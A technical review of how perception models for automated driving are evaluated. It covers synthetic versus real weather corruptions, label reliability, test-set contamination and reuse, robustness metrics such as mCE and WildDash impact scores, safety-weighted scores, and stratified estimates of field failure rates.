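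DashBench tests language models that describe video. GPT-5, the best of the 25 models tested, described the event correctly in 46.52 per cent of the clips. It scored 97.83 per cent on the simpler question of whether a clip showed anything unusual or dangerous. But every clip does, so a program that always answered yes would score 100 per cent. A test set made up only of hard cases can't measure false alarms on ordinary driving.

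ExceptionDrive consists of edited photographs. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined 850 scenes from nuScenes with 21 kinds of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface, which gave 17,850 combinations. They screened these for suitability with a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, and kept 3,446. They then inserted the hazards with an image editor, and a second round of automatic review left 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. People checked 168 of these pairs and rejected five. At that rate, about 95 of the 3,181 pairs would be faulty.

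The main advantage of this method is that each pair differs only in the edit, so any change in a system's output must come from the edit. The cause could still be a visible flaw in the editing rather than the hazard. ExceptionDrive is also limited as a perception test because it scores the path a driving system plans. A system that detects the hazard but steers badly fails in the same way as one that never detects it.

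PeSOTIF, a set of 1,126 frames designed around ISO 21448, includes both real and artificial difficulties. One part covers degraded surroundings, with separate groups for natural effects such as rain and handcrafted ones such as artificial glare. The other covers objects, including overturned trucks. Because the natural and handcrafted groups are separate, researchers can check whether the same models do best on both.

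### Do artificial images give the same results as real ones?

Artificial images can help a team choose between two detectors if the detector that scores higher on them also scores higher on real images. Using them to estimate how many pedestrians a detector misses in fog is much harder, because its score on the artificial images must match its score on real ones.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models and two specialised detectors on PeSOTIF, and their ranking differed between natural and handcrafted degradations. Gemini 3 had the highest average precision on the natural ones, ahead of both detectors, but YOLOv5, the older detector, beat every other model on the handcrafted ones. The two groups contain different scenes and effects, so the handcrafting may not be the cause. Still,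 a team that had only the handcrafted images would have picked YOLOv5 over Gemini 3.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and real corruptions more systematically in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took about two dozen segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and scored them on 15 standard digital corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in rain, fog, snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on the digital corruptions predicted scores on the real scenes perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't predict them at all.

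| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they conclude from the first row that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not photograph bad weather. With a correlation of 0.349, scores on artificial fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores on real fog (0.349² ≈ 0.12). Frost scores predict real-fog scores better than artificial-fog scores do, which suggests that much of the overall correlation reflects something general, perhaps that good networks do better on everything. Such a correlation helps researchers pick a good network, but they can learn little from it about how the network handles fog.

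Research on training also gives reason to doubt artificial fog. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), a detector trained only on artificial fog did no better on real fog than one trained on clear images.

In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of adding rain to Cityscapes images, including their own method, CascadeRS. They asked 77 people to rank the results by realism and ran three segmentation networks on them, with real rain images from ACDC as the reference.

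| Method | Points for realism | Segmentation scores |
|---|---|---|
| PBR | 1,131 | Well below those on real rain |
| Cityscapes-Rain | 1,604 | Closer to clear weather |
| TPSeNCE | 1,718 | Closer to clear weather |
| CascadeRS | 2,015 | Similar to real rain for one network, with larger drops for the other two |

A developer who tested with PBR would get false alarms, and one who used Cityscapes-Rain or TPSeNCE would be falsely reassured. People rated TPSeNCE second for realism, yet its images were still too easy, so human judgements of realism are a poor check on a test image. CascadeRS matched the real images best, but this may be partly luck, because similar overall scores can come from different difficulties. Reflections on the wet road lowered the scores more than the streaks of rain did, while the real images often have drops on the lens, which CascadeRS does not reproduce. The real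 images are also an imperfect reference, because ACDC differs from Cityscapes in more than the weather.

Tests with added objects have had mixed results. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared generated drone images with real ones in two cases. In the first, an image generator added debris to real photographs of roads. Four systems scored lower on the 200 generated images than on 76 real ones, but ranked in the same order. In the second, four other detectors looked for vehicles and people in 446 generated images and 1,610 real ones. All four scored higher on the generated images, the best detector changed, and three of the six pairwise rankings reversed, as many as a random ordering would reverse on average. The researchers did not calculate margins of error for this case, and the generated images showed different kinds of scene from the real ones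 and too few small objects. The second case therefore shows that matching labels are not enough, but it does not show what went wrong.

Simulators have similar problems, and some of them have nothing to do with how a picture looks. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) describes a simulated copy of real streets, made so that each simulated frame matches a real one. Detectors reached only 47.5 to 57.6 per cent of their real score on the reconstructed frames, and a further step that made the frames look more realistic brought one of them to nearly 70 per cent. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) lists four differences that mattered for lidar copies of two road junctions:

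- The copies contained no walking pedestrians.
- Their frames had about 220,000 points, against 50,000 in the real test frames.
- Their objects were smaller and sparser, with boxes drawn more tightly than human annotators draw them.
- One copy was out of line with the real sensor's coordinates.

The tight boxes matter because a detector can find a car and still lose marks for drawing the box by the wrong convention.

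There is a lot of research on closing this gap, but it offers limited help in judging a particular test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies, only 61 of which reported more than one kind of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes). There is therefore little evidence about which visible differences would change a test's result.

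On these results, artificial fog or rain is best treated as a separate condition from real fog or rain until someone has compared the two using the models in question. Even a hundred real images would show whether a detector that finds 90 per cent of cars in artificial fog finds only 60 per cent in real fog, though they would not be enough to rank two detectors of similar quality.

### Labels are least certain where images are hardest

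People's labels are least reliable in fog, at night and at long range. This limits how small an error rate a test can measure. Suppose a model has to decide whether an image contains a pedestrian. If it is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the labels are wrong in a share $q$, independently of the model, the two disagree in a share

$$e(1-q) + (1-e)q.$$

Embacher and colleagues required labelling accuracy above 98 per cent, which is strict for work on this scale. With a label error rate $q$ of 2 per cent, a perfect model would appear to be wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and a model that is actually wrong in 1 per cent would appear to be wrong in 2.96 per cent, about three times as many.

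In fog, however, the mistakes of annotators and models are probably not independent. If a pedestrian is so faint that both the annotator and the model miss them, the test counts the model as correct, so the measured error can be lower than the true error. Using another model to draft the labels adds to this risk, because the two models may make the same mistakes. In CODA, a model called CLIP suggested the classes, and in DashBench, OpenAI's o3 wrote the first descriptions. People corrected both, but someone correcting a plausible draft may not look for what it omits.

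Dataset builders often remove doubtful cases. Manalu and colleagues kept only clips in which people could identify the hazard without doubt from 16 frames. Embacher and colleagues left out objects that were at least 90 per cent hidden. Li and colleagues put objects that nobody could recognise in a class called "misc". This makes the labels more trustworthy but takes out some of the hardest cases, so the score applies only to images that people could interpret. If a team reports how many cases it dropped, an assessor can at least see how much the test leaves out.

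Artificial images can have the opposite fault. When a program adds thick fog to a clear photograph, the original label stays even if the pedestrian can no longer be seen. The test then counts a miss that no person or model could have avoided.

Annotators can label a hard image better if they use information that the model under test did not have. In video, they can go forward to a frame in which the pedestrian is closer. Lidar may show a person whom the camera misses in the dark. In a staged scene, the team can measure where it put the dummy.

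### Images and places the model has already met

A model can benefit even when test images only resemble its training images. The crash dataset mentioned above was recorded at ten frames a second. If its 48,144 frames were split at random, almost every test frame would have a near-copy in the training data, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. Keeping all the frames from each crash together in either the training or the test data avoids this, but the dataset contains only ten crashes.

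When a test set is assembled from older datasets, a model may already have trained on some of its images. Embacher and colleagues kept the original training and test splits of all eleven sources, so no official test image becomes a training image. For CODA, Li and colleagues evaluated detectors trained on datasets other than its three sources. Overlap is harder to rule out in DashBench. One tested model had trained on part of RoadSocial, which supplied the benchmark's 314 social-media clips, so its training data may have included some of them. The general-purpose models could also have trained on public clips. *What's in Common?* (2025) notes that such contamination is difficult to avoid once a benchmark is publicly available online.

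ExceptionDrive's test scenes probably overlap with the training data of some planners it tests. Its 850 source scenes match the combined size of the nuScenes training and validation sets (700 and 150 scenes), and some of the planners had trained on nuScenes. Unusually, this overlap could lower a planner's score. A planner that has memorized the human driver's path through a scene could follow it into the new hazard, and so score worse than it would on an unfamiliar street.

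Training and test images can also be too alike because the same generator made them. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures from 13 generators and tested each classifier on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs. The classifier trained on pictures from the generator SDXL turbo was 99.2 per cent accurate on generated pictures and 10.3 per cent accurate on real ones. A classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.0 per cent on the real ones. A team that adds generated fog to its training data and then tests on fog from the same generator could therefore get an excellent score that is almost no help in predicting how the model will perform on the road.

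### Using the same test set again and again

A model can become tuned to a test set without training on it. Developers keep a change if it raises the score, and some of those rises are luck. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes how companies now continuously collect a model's mistakes, relabel them, retrain the model and release it. If mistakes on the test set enter that loop, the test set gradually becomes training data.

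The best-known evidence on reusing test sets is reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and another image collection, both of which researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on the other collection. But models that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. That margin should have shrunk if the progress had come from tuning to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected, which left about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.

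Those test sets contained 10,000 and 50,000 images, however, and luck matters much more in a small set of hard cases. Take the detector from the first section that finds 60 per cent of 200 pedestrians in fog. The standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Suppose the developers try 20 versions, all equally good, and keep the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen version will appear to find between 66 and 67 per cent of the pedestrians. With 20,000 pedestrians, choosing this way would inflate the score by only about 0.6 points. The inflation is smaller when versions make many of the same mistakes, as real ones do, but larger when the 200 pedestrians come from a few foggy drives, because they carry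 less information than 200 from separate drives.

One way to limit tuning to the test set is to hide its labels. Embacher and colleagues keep the SearchAD test labels on a private server, and developers submit their results to get a score. This slows tuning but doesn't prevent it, because each score reveals something about the labels, and the test images come from public datasets that anyone could label. A safety test would be stricter if it also hid the images and limited the number of submissions.

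The test is also fairer if the people who choose the images do not develop the model. They have no reason to leave out conditions that the model handles badly, and they are less likely to share the developers' assumptions about what is difficult. As another safeguard, Zhi and colleagues fixed the models, settings and scoring rules before comparing any results.

The most thorough remedy is to replace the images. This is practical for fog, which returns every autumn, but much less so for crashes or wheelchairs, which take a long time to find. A lower score on the new set would also be ambiguous, as it was for Recht and colleagues, because either the developers had tuned their model to the old images or the new ones are harder. Testing a second model that nobody tuned on the old set, perhaps from another company, can help determine which explanation is right. If both models lose ten points,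 the new images are probably harder, but if only the developers' model does, its old score was probably too high.

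## How is robustness to a known hard case measured?

Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up under a stated change of conditions. Testers can measure it in several ways, and their choice of measure can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose detectors D and E search for the same pedestrians, first in clear images and then in copies with artificial fog at five increasing densities. The table shows the percentage of pedestrians each detector finds.

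| | Clear | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 98 | 96 | 94 | 91 | 65 | 34 |
| **E** | 84 | 82 | 78 | 74 | 70 | 66 |

Let $S_0$ be the score on the clear images, $S_k$ the score at fog density $k$, $\bar S$ the average over the five densities, and $r$ a required minimum, here 90 per cent.

| Measure | Formula | Question | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice score | $\bar S$ | How well does the model do in fog? | 76% | 74% |
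| Drop | $S_0 - \bar S$ | How much does fog cost it? | 22 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | $1 - \bar S / S_0$ | What share of its performance does it lose? | 22% | 12% |
| Worst slice | $\min_k S_k$ | How bad does it get? | 34% | 66% |
| Breaking point | smallest $k$ with $S_k < r$ | Where does it first miss the requirement? | Fog 4 | Clear |

D finds slightly more people in fog, but E has less than half the drop. That is because E also misses more people in sunshine, which doesn't help a pedestrian in fog, so the slice score is a better guide than the drop for choosing a detector. The drop is more useful for finding out what is wrong. Most of D's misses come from thick fog, so more foggy training images might help, whereas E needs to improve at finding pedestrians in general.

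One method in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, from ISO/IEC (2025), measures robustness by the drop in performance. Testers set a threshold in advance, and a model counts as robust if its drop stays below that threshold. With a threshold of 15 points, model E would pass and model D would fail, although D finds more pedestrians in clear weather and in the three thinner fogs. The draft treats ordinary performance as a separate property, so a team using this method should also set a minimum score.

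Each foggy image in the example has a clear twin, which ISO/IEC calls a minimal pair, so only the fog can explain the drop. Real fog rarely comes in pairs, and testers usually have to compare two sets of different scenes. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* shows what can happen then. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) gives these segmentation scores on ACDC, the set of real street scenes in bad conditions, for two versions of one network:

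| Trained on | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ACDC images | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| All ACDC conditions | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Both versions did better in fog than in clear weather. Fog doesn't help a camera, so the foggy scenes were presumably easier for some other reason, perhaps that they contained fewer small objects.

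The worst slice is night, where even the version trained on night images scores 16 points below the average. The worst score also depends on how finely the tester divides the data. Splitting night into dry and rainy nights may expose a weakness, but each slice then has fewer images, which makes its score noisier, and the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance.

### Averaging over severities

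Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ordinary photographs at five severities each. Some kinds are harder than others, so the researchers divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

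$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). A value of 100 per cent means that the model does as badly as AlexNet. To measure the drop instead, the researchers first subtract each model's error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

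If E replaced AlexNet as the reference model, D's corruption error for fog would be 24/26, or 92 per cent, and its relative corruption error would be 22/10, or 220 per cent. The same reversal occurs with real classifiers, though to a lesser degree.

| Classifier | Error on clean images (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
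| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better accuracy on all images. DenseNet-121 is a little less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images and corruption raises its error rate less.

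The mCE is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it does not measure how often they would fail in the real world. The researchers' formal definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, whereas the mCE gives all 15 kinds and all five severities equal weight. Dividing by AlexNet's errors then changes the weights again, so one extra percentage point of error counts twice as much on a corruption where AlexNet averaged 40 per cent error as on one where it averaged 80 per cent.

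The same paper also measures how stable a model's answers are. Each test sequence shows one photograph changing slightly from frame to frame, and the "flip probability" is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the classifier changes its answer. When the image was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6 per cent. This measure avoids the cost of labelling, but it doesn't detect consistent errors, so a detector that misses the same pedestrian in every frame would have a flip probability of zero.

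### Finding the breaking point

An average over severities doesn't show the severity at which a model starts to fail. D meets a requirement of 90 per cent up to the third fog density and then falls sharply, while E never meets it. If the requirement were 60 per cent, D would first fail at the fifth density and E would pass every test. The ranking therefore depends on the requirement, which has to come from the design of the vehicle.

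Testers find a model's breaking point by raising the severity in steps until the model no longer meets the requirement. In the fog tests by Schmidt and colleagues, the P2F network's score fell from 73.6 to 68.5 per cent as fog density rose from 0.01 to 0.02. With a requirement of 70 per cent, the breaking point lies between those densities, and locating it more precisely would take more tests in that range. The ISO/IEC draft describes related methods, such as adding increasingly strong noise to see how much it takes to change the output, or estimating the smallest change that alters the model's decision. It recommends using the smallest-change estimates only to compare models.

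A breaking point is more useful than an average if engineers can express it in terms of real road conditions. If a stop-sign recogniser fails beyond a certain density of haze, and the car can measure haze, the car can slow down before the haze gets that thick. Finding the breaking point requires finely graded test images, which are usually artificial and may not be realistic. It also helps if performance falls steadily, because a model that fails at medium severity and recovers at high severity has more than one boundary to find.

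### WildDash: ten hazards on real roads

In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues scored each hazard separately on real driving images. They took frames from YouTube dashcam videos from many countries and rated each frame "none", "low" or "high" for ten groups of visual hazards. A hazard was rated "high" if it clearly affected large parts of the image or the appearance of people or vehicles. The benchmark had 141 ordinary test cases and 15 "negative" ones, which have no normal correct answer.

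The task was semantic segmentation, and the usual score for a class is the intersection over union (IoU),

$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of pixels correctly given that class, $FP$ the number wrongly given it, and $FN$ the number that should have had it and didn't. The mean IoU is the average over all classes.

A network trained on Cityscapes had a mean IoU of 63.8 per cent on Cityscapes and 15.4 per cent on WildDash. Unfamiliar streets and cameras probably explain much of this drop. The network also scored only 30.3 per cent on Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection that *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) describes as mainly clear daytime scenes. The drop on Mapillary Vistas was more than two thirds as large as the drop on WildDash, even though its images contain few visual hazards.

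For a stronger network, trained on 18,000 Mapillary images, the researchers broke the WildDash results down by hazard.

| Hazard group | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure, including glare | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure, including night | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Hood: the car's own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Coverage: snow, leaves or other changes to the road surface | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
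| Lens distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 |
| Windscreen: smudges, drops, reflections | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
| Variations: unusual examples of a class | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
| Particles: fog, rain, snow in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

The last column condenses the three scores into one:

$$\text{impact} = 1 - \frac{\min(S_{\text{low}}, S_{\text{high}})}{\max(S_{\text{none}}, S_{\text{low}})}.$$

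For overexposure, the impact is $1 - 17.0/32.2 = 0.47$, so the network lost 47 per cent of its score. "Low" appears in both the numerator and the denominator because the researchers regarded mild hazards as borderline cases. The paper's printed formula swaps "none" and "high", which would give overexposure an impact of zero. The version on the WildDash website, with the sign reversed, matches the table apart from rounding.

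The individual rows are hard to interpret because they compare different images, as with fog in ACDC, and an overexposed scene may be difficult for reasons other than its exposure. Heavily blurred images scored higher than sharp ones, and blur's impact of 0.08 comes entirely from the mildly blurred group. Images without occlusion scored worse than images with it. The group for fog, which appears almost harmless, mixes thick fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and the researchers planned to split it. Some groups must also have been small, since there were only 141 images.

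For the successor, WildDash 2, Zendel and colleagues added a significance test, which estimates how likely such a difference would be if the hazard had no effect. They applied it to panoptic segmentation, in which the model must also separate individual objects of the same class. For a network trained on Mapillary, seven of the ten hazards had a significant effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold. After further training on a mixture that included WildDash 2 images, only four did, which the researchers took as a sign of better generalisation. This is only partly convincing, because a serious weakness can easily miss the threshold when there are few examples. Particles still lowered the retrained network's score by 15 per cent, with a p-value of 0.06, and heavy particles appear in only 1.9 per cent of the dataset's frames.

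An impact score, like any relative drop, can be smaller for a model that performs worse overall. On WildDash's panoptic leaderboard, the top entry has an average score of 27.8 per cent and loses 21 per cent of its performance to blur, while the third entry averages 24.2 per cent but loses 9 per cent. Impact scores are more useful for showing differences that the average hides. The second entry's average of 27.4 per cent is close to the first's, but it loses 42 per cent of its performance to particles, compared with 22 per cent for the first.

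### Where the scores stand now

The fall from 63.8 to 15.4 per cent is for a network from 2018. Networks built on large pretrained vision models now perform much better on unfamiliar streets and weather. *Rein++* (2025) reports an average of 71.7 per cent across the driving collections ACDC, Mapillary and BDD100K, for a model whose only driving images in training came from Cityscapes. The 2018 Cityscapes network scored 30.3 per cent on Mapillary. The two figures cover different mixtures of images, but the improvement is too large for that to explain.

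WildDash 2 has 776 benchmark images, 144 of them negative, and more classes than the original, so its scores cannot be compared with those from 2018. *Automated Label Unification for Multi-Dataset Semantic Segmentation with GNNs* (2024) reported an overall semantic segmentation score of 50.0 per cent, the best on the leaderboard at the time.

Much recent work uses ACDC instead. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reached 72.9 per cent on ACDC's test images by adapting a Cityscapes model to the new conditions. *ICM* (September 2026), which builds on the pretrained model DINOv3, reported a gain of more than 1.9 points over earlier adaptation methods.

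Night remains the hardest condition. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a model trained on Cityscapes and not adapted scored 69.2 per cent in fog, 59.8 in rain, 57.5 in snow and 40.3 at night. Training on ACDC itself helps but does not close the gap between night and the other conditions. The efficient network in *LiDSeg* (2026), trained this way, reached only 54.9 to 56.0 per cent at night.

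### Images with no reliable answer

If a camera delivers a black frame, a detector may return an empty list of pedestrians, as it would for an empty road. Negative test cases check whether the detector instead signals that no reliable output is possible, as it should, so that the vehicle can slow down or use other sensors.

Five of the 15 negative cases in the first WildDash were altered street scenes, such as one turned upside down. Another five showed noise or almost nothing, such as a white wall at close range. The other five showed things outside the task, such as an aquarium and an anthill. For segmentation, the safe response is to label the doubtful pixels "void" (invalid).

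Some negative test images still contain recognisable things, and a model that correctly labels the road in an upside-down street has not made a mistake. According to its website, WildDash therefore accepts either "void" or the best available label for each pixel in these images. A model that labelled everything void would get full marks on the negative cases but fail the ordinary ones, where void counts as an error. WildDash 2 combines the two kinds in proportion to their numbers, 18.6 per cent negative and 81.4 per cent ordinary. These proportions do not indicate how often cameras fail.

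Ordinary tests give developers little reason to build in a void response. Zendel and colleagues argue that a model can only gain by guessing, since a void response always lowers its score. This is slightly too strong, because a wrong guess also counts as a false positive for the guessed class. But benchmarks such as Cityscapes ignore regions that have no valid label, so a model can label them as road without penalty.

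Performance on negative cases can differ widely between models that otherwise perform similarly. In the 2018 tests, Zendel and colleagues compared networks trained on a small and a large selection of Mapillary images. The network trained on the small selection scored 27.4 per cent on the WildDash benchmark and 12.9 per cent on the negative cases, while the other scored 29.8 and 27.4 per cent. The model in *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) had the best score at the time on ordinary WildDash 2 images, but lost the overall lead because of the negative images.

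A model can simply assign void labels wherever its confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold has to be the same for every image, so raising it also removes correct labels from difficult but ordinary scenes, such as a dim figure at night. A combined score hides this trade-off. The BRAVO challenge gives one score for accuracy and the quality of confidence values under disturbed conditions, and a separate score for detecting unknown objects (Vu, Valle and colleagues, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, 2024). Its images include real bad weather, artificial lens flare and strange objects inserted into street scenes (*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, 2024).

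### Weighting errors by danger

None of these scores reflects where an error occurs. Safety-weighted metrics are meant to correct this, usually by considering how close an object is and whether it is on a collision course. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car approaching at 10 metres per second, it is three seconds. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a car that is behind and driving in the opposite direction poses no immediate danger.

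*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 100 per cent and its recall 56 per cent, but its safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist at risk of a fatal collision.

Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?* (2023), adapted IoU in a more gradual way. They multiply the errors at each pixel $i$ by a weight $w_i$:

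$$IoU_w = \frac{\sum_i TP_i}{\sum_i \left[TP_i + w_i\,(FP_i + FN_i)\right]}.$$

With 100 correct and 50 wrong pixels, the ordinary IoU is 67 per cent. If every wrong pixel has a weight of 2, it falls to 50 per cent, and with a weight of 0.5 it rises to 80. Five criteria determine the weight:

- how many people are nearby in the image
- how unsure the network is
- how unusual the predicted class is at that position
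- the time to collision
- the cost of the confusion, based on the monetary cost of injuries, with mistaking a person for road among the most expensive

Weighting barely changed the IoU score on the Cityscapes validation images, from 80.23 to 80.35 per cent, but lowered it from 74.12 to 72.33 per cent on a small subset chosen to contain corner cases. The researchers also simulated a dangerous error by changing part of a person to "road" in the network's output. The ordinary IoU for that image was 60.67 per cent, close to the single-image average of 61.47, while the weighted score was 56.03. The test shows how little a missing person affects ordinary IoU. It is weaker evidence that the weighted metric singles out such errors, because weighting lowered the score of another crowded, unaltered scene by more, from 63.29 to 57.03 per cent.

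Two of the criteria are questionable for a safety test. The first raises the weight when the network is uncertain, so mistaking a pedestrian for road counts less if the network is confident. Confident errors are the kind the rest of the car is least likely to catch, though this weighting may help in searching for difficult images. The second, time to collision, is calculated with one constant speed for the whole scene, so it depends only on distance. An oncoming car and one driving away get the same weight at 30 metres.

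Single images also cannot show how long an error lasts. A detector running at ten frames per second might miss 20 different pedestrians for one frame each, or one pedestrian for 20 frames in a row. Both count as 20 errors, but a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during a one-frame miss and 28 metres during a 20-frame miss. A test on video can record the longest run of misses for each person. Some safety metrics include detection time. *EPSM* (2025) deliberately leaves out tracking over time and weights individual detections by how critical the object is and how severe a collision would be.

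The main objection to all such weights is that they depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. Breitenstein and colleagues assume a speed of 50 km/h and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which gives a critical distance of up to 60 metres. If the car reacted in half a second, it would need about 28 metres less. A faster car would need more, and a second sensor might make some camera errors harmless. The same perception model could therefore deserve different safety scores in two vehicles. Some researchers avoid fixed weights by running a planner on the model's output and measuring how far the planned path changes. But this ties the score to one planner, and *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that it does not give an interpretable physical quantity for each error.

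Unweighted scores also involve a choice of weights, and a worse one, because they count a pedestrian 500 metres away the same as one in front of the bumper. It is better to state the assumptions openly. A team could require, for example, that the detector never miss a pedestrian within 60 metres for more than half a second, and report how often it failed for each hazard. An assessor who thinks the car needs 80 metres can then say so, which is much harder when the 60-metre threshold is only implicit in a weighted average.

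## Can a score on an enriched test set be turned into a failure rate in use?

An enriched test set does not directly give the field failure rate, which is how often a model fails in actual use, with every condition occurring at its natural frequency. Willers and colleagues warn against mixing rare scenarios into general test data because of a basic assumption of statistical learning theory. A test result carries over to the open world only if the test data, the training data and the inputs in use are independent samples from the same probability distribution, and adding extra images of rare situations breaks that assumption.

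The assumption is a little stricter than a team needs to estimate how often a finished model fails. The test data must match use and be new to the model, but the training data can come from anywhere. For example, a detector trained only in Spain may do badly in Finland, but a team can still estimate its failure rate there from a random sample of Finnish driving.

The usual way to estimate a failure rate in use from an enriched test set is to keep the rare conditions in separate slices and weight each slice's failure rate by how often its condition occurs in use. This works for conditions that someone has listed, if the team knows their frequencies, samples each slice fairly and has enough independent examples.

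### Weighting the slices

Divide use into conditions that don't overlap and that together cover everything. Let $w_i$ be the share of all pedestrians whom the car meets under condition $i$, and $p_i$ the share of those whom the detector misses. Every missed pedestrian belongs to exactly one condition, so the overall miss rate is

$$p = \sum_i P(\text{condition } i)\,P(\text{miss} \mid \text{condition } i) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

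Statisticians call the conditions strata and the result a stratified estimate. The test set supplies the $p_i$, but the $w_i$ must come from another source.

Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in fog and 0.5 per cent of all others.

| | Share in fog | Calculation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.1% | 0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.5% | 0.51% |
| Enriched test set | 50% | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.5% | 5.25% |
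| Use, if fog is ten times as common | 1% | 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.5% | 0.595% |

The pooled score on the enriched set is about ten times the failure rate in use, even though the scores on both slices are correct. Weighting each slice by how often its cases occur in use removes the error.

The last row shows the estimate if the team has the frequency of fog wrong by a factor of ten. It rises by only about a sixth, because most misses happen outside fog. The better a model is in ordinary conditions, the more its estimated failure rate depends on the assumed frequencies of rare ones. If this detector missed only 0.01 per cent of pedestrians outside fog, the field rate would be 0.02 per cent with the lower frequency of fog and 0.11 per cent with the higher one, more than five times as much.

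A related method gives each image its own weight. If a team selects image $i$ from a pool of $N$ with known probability $\pi_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

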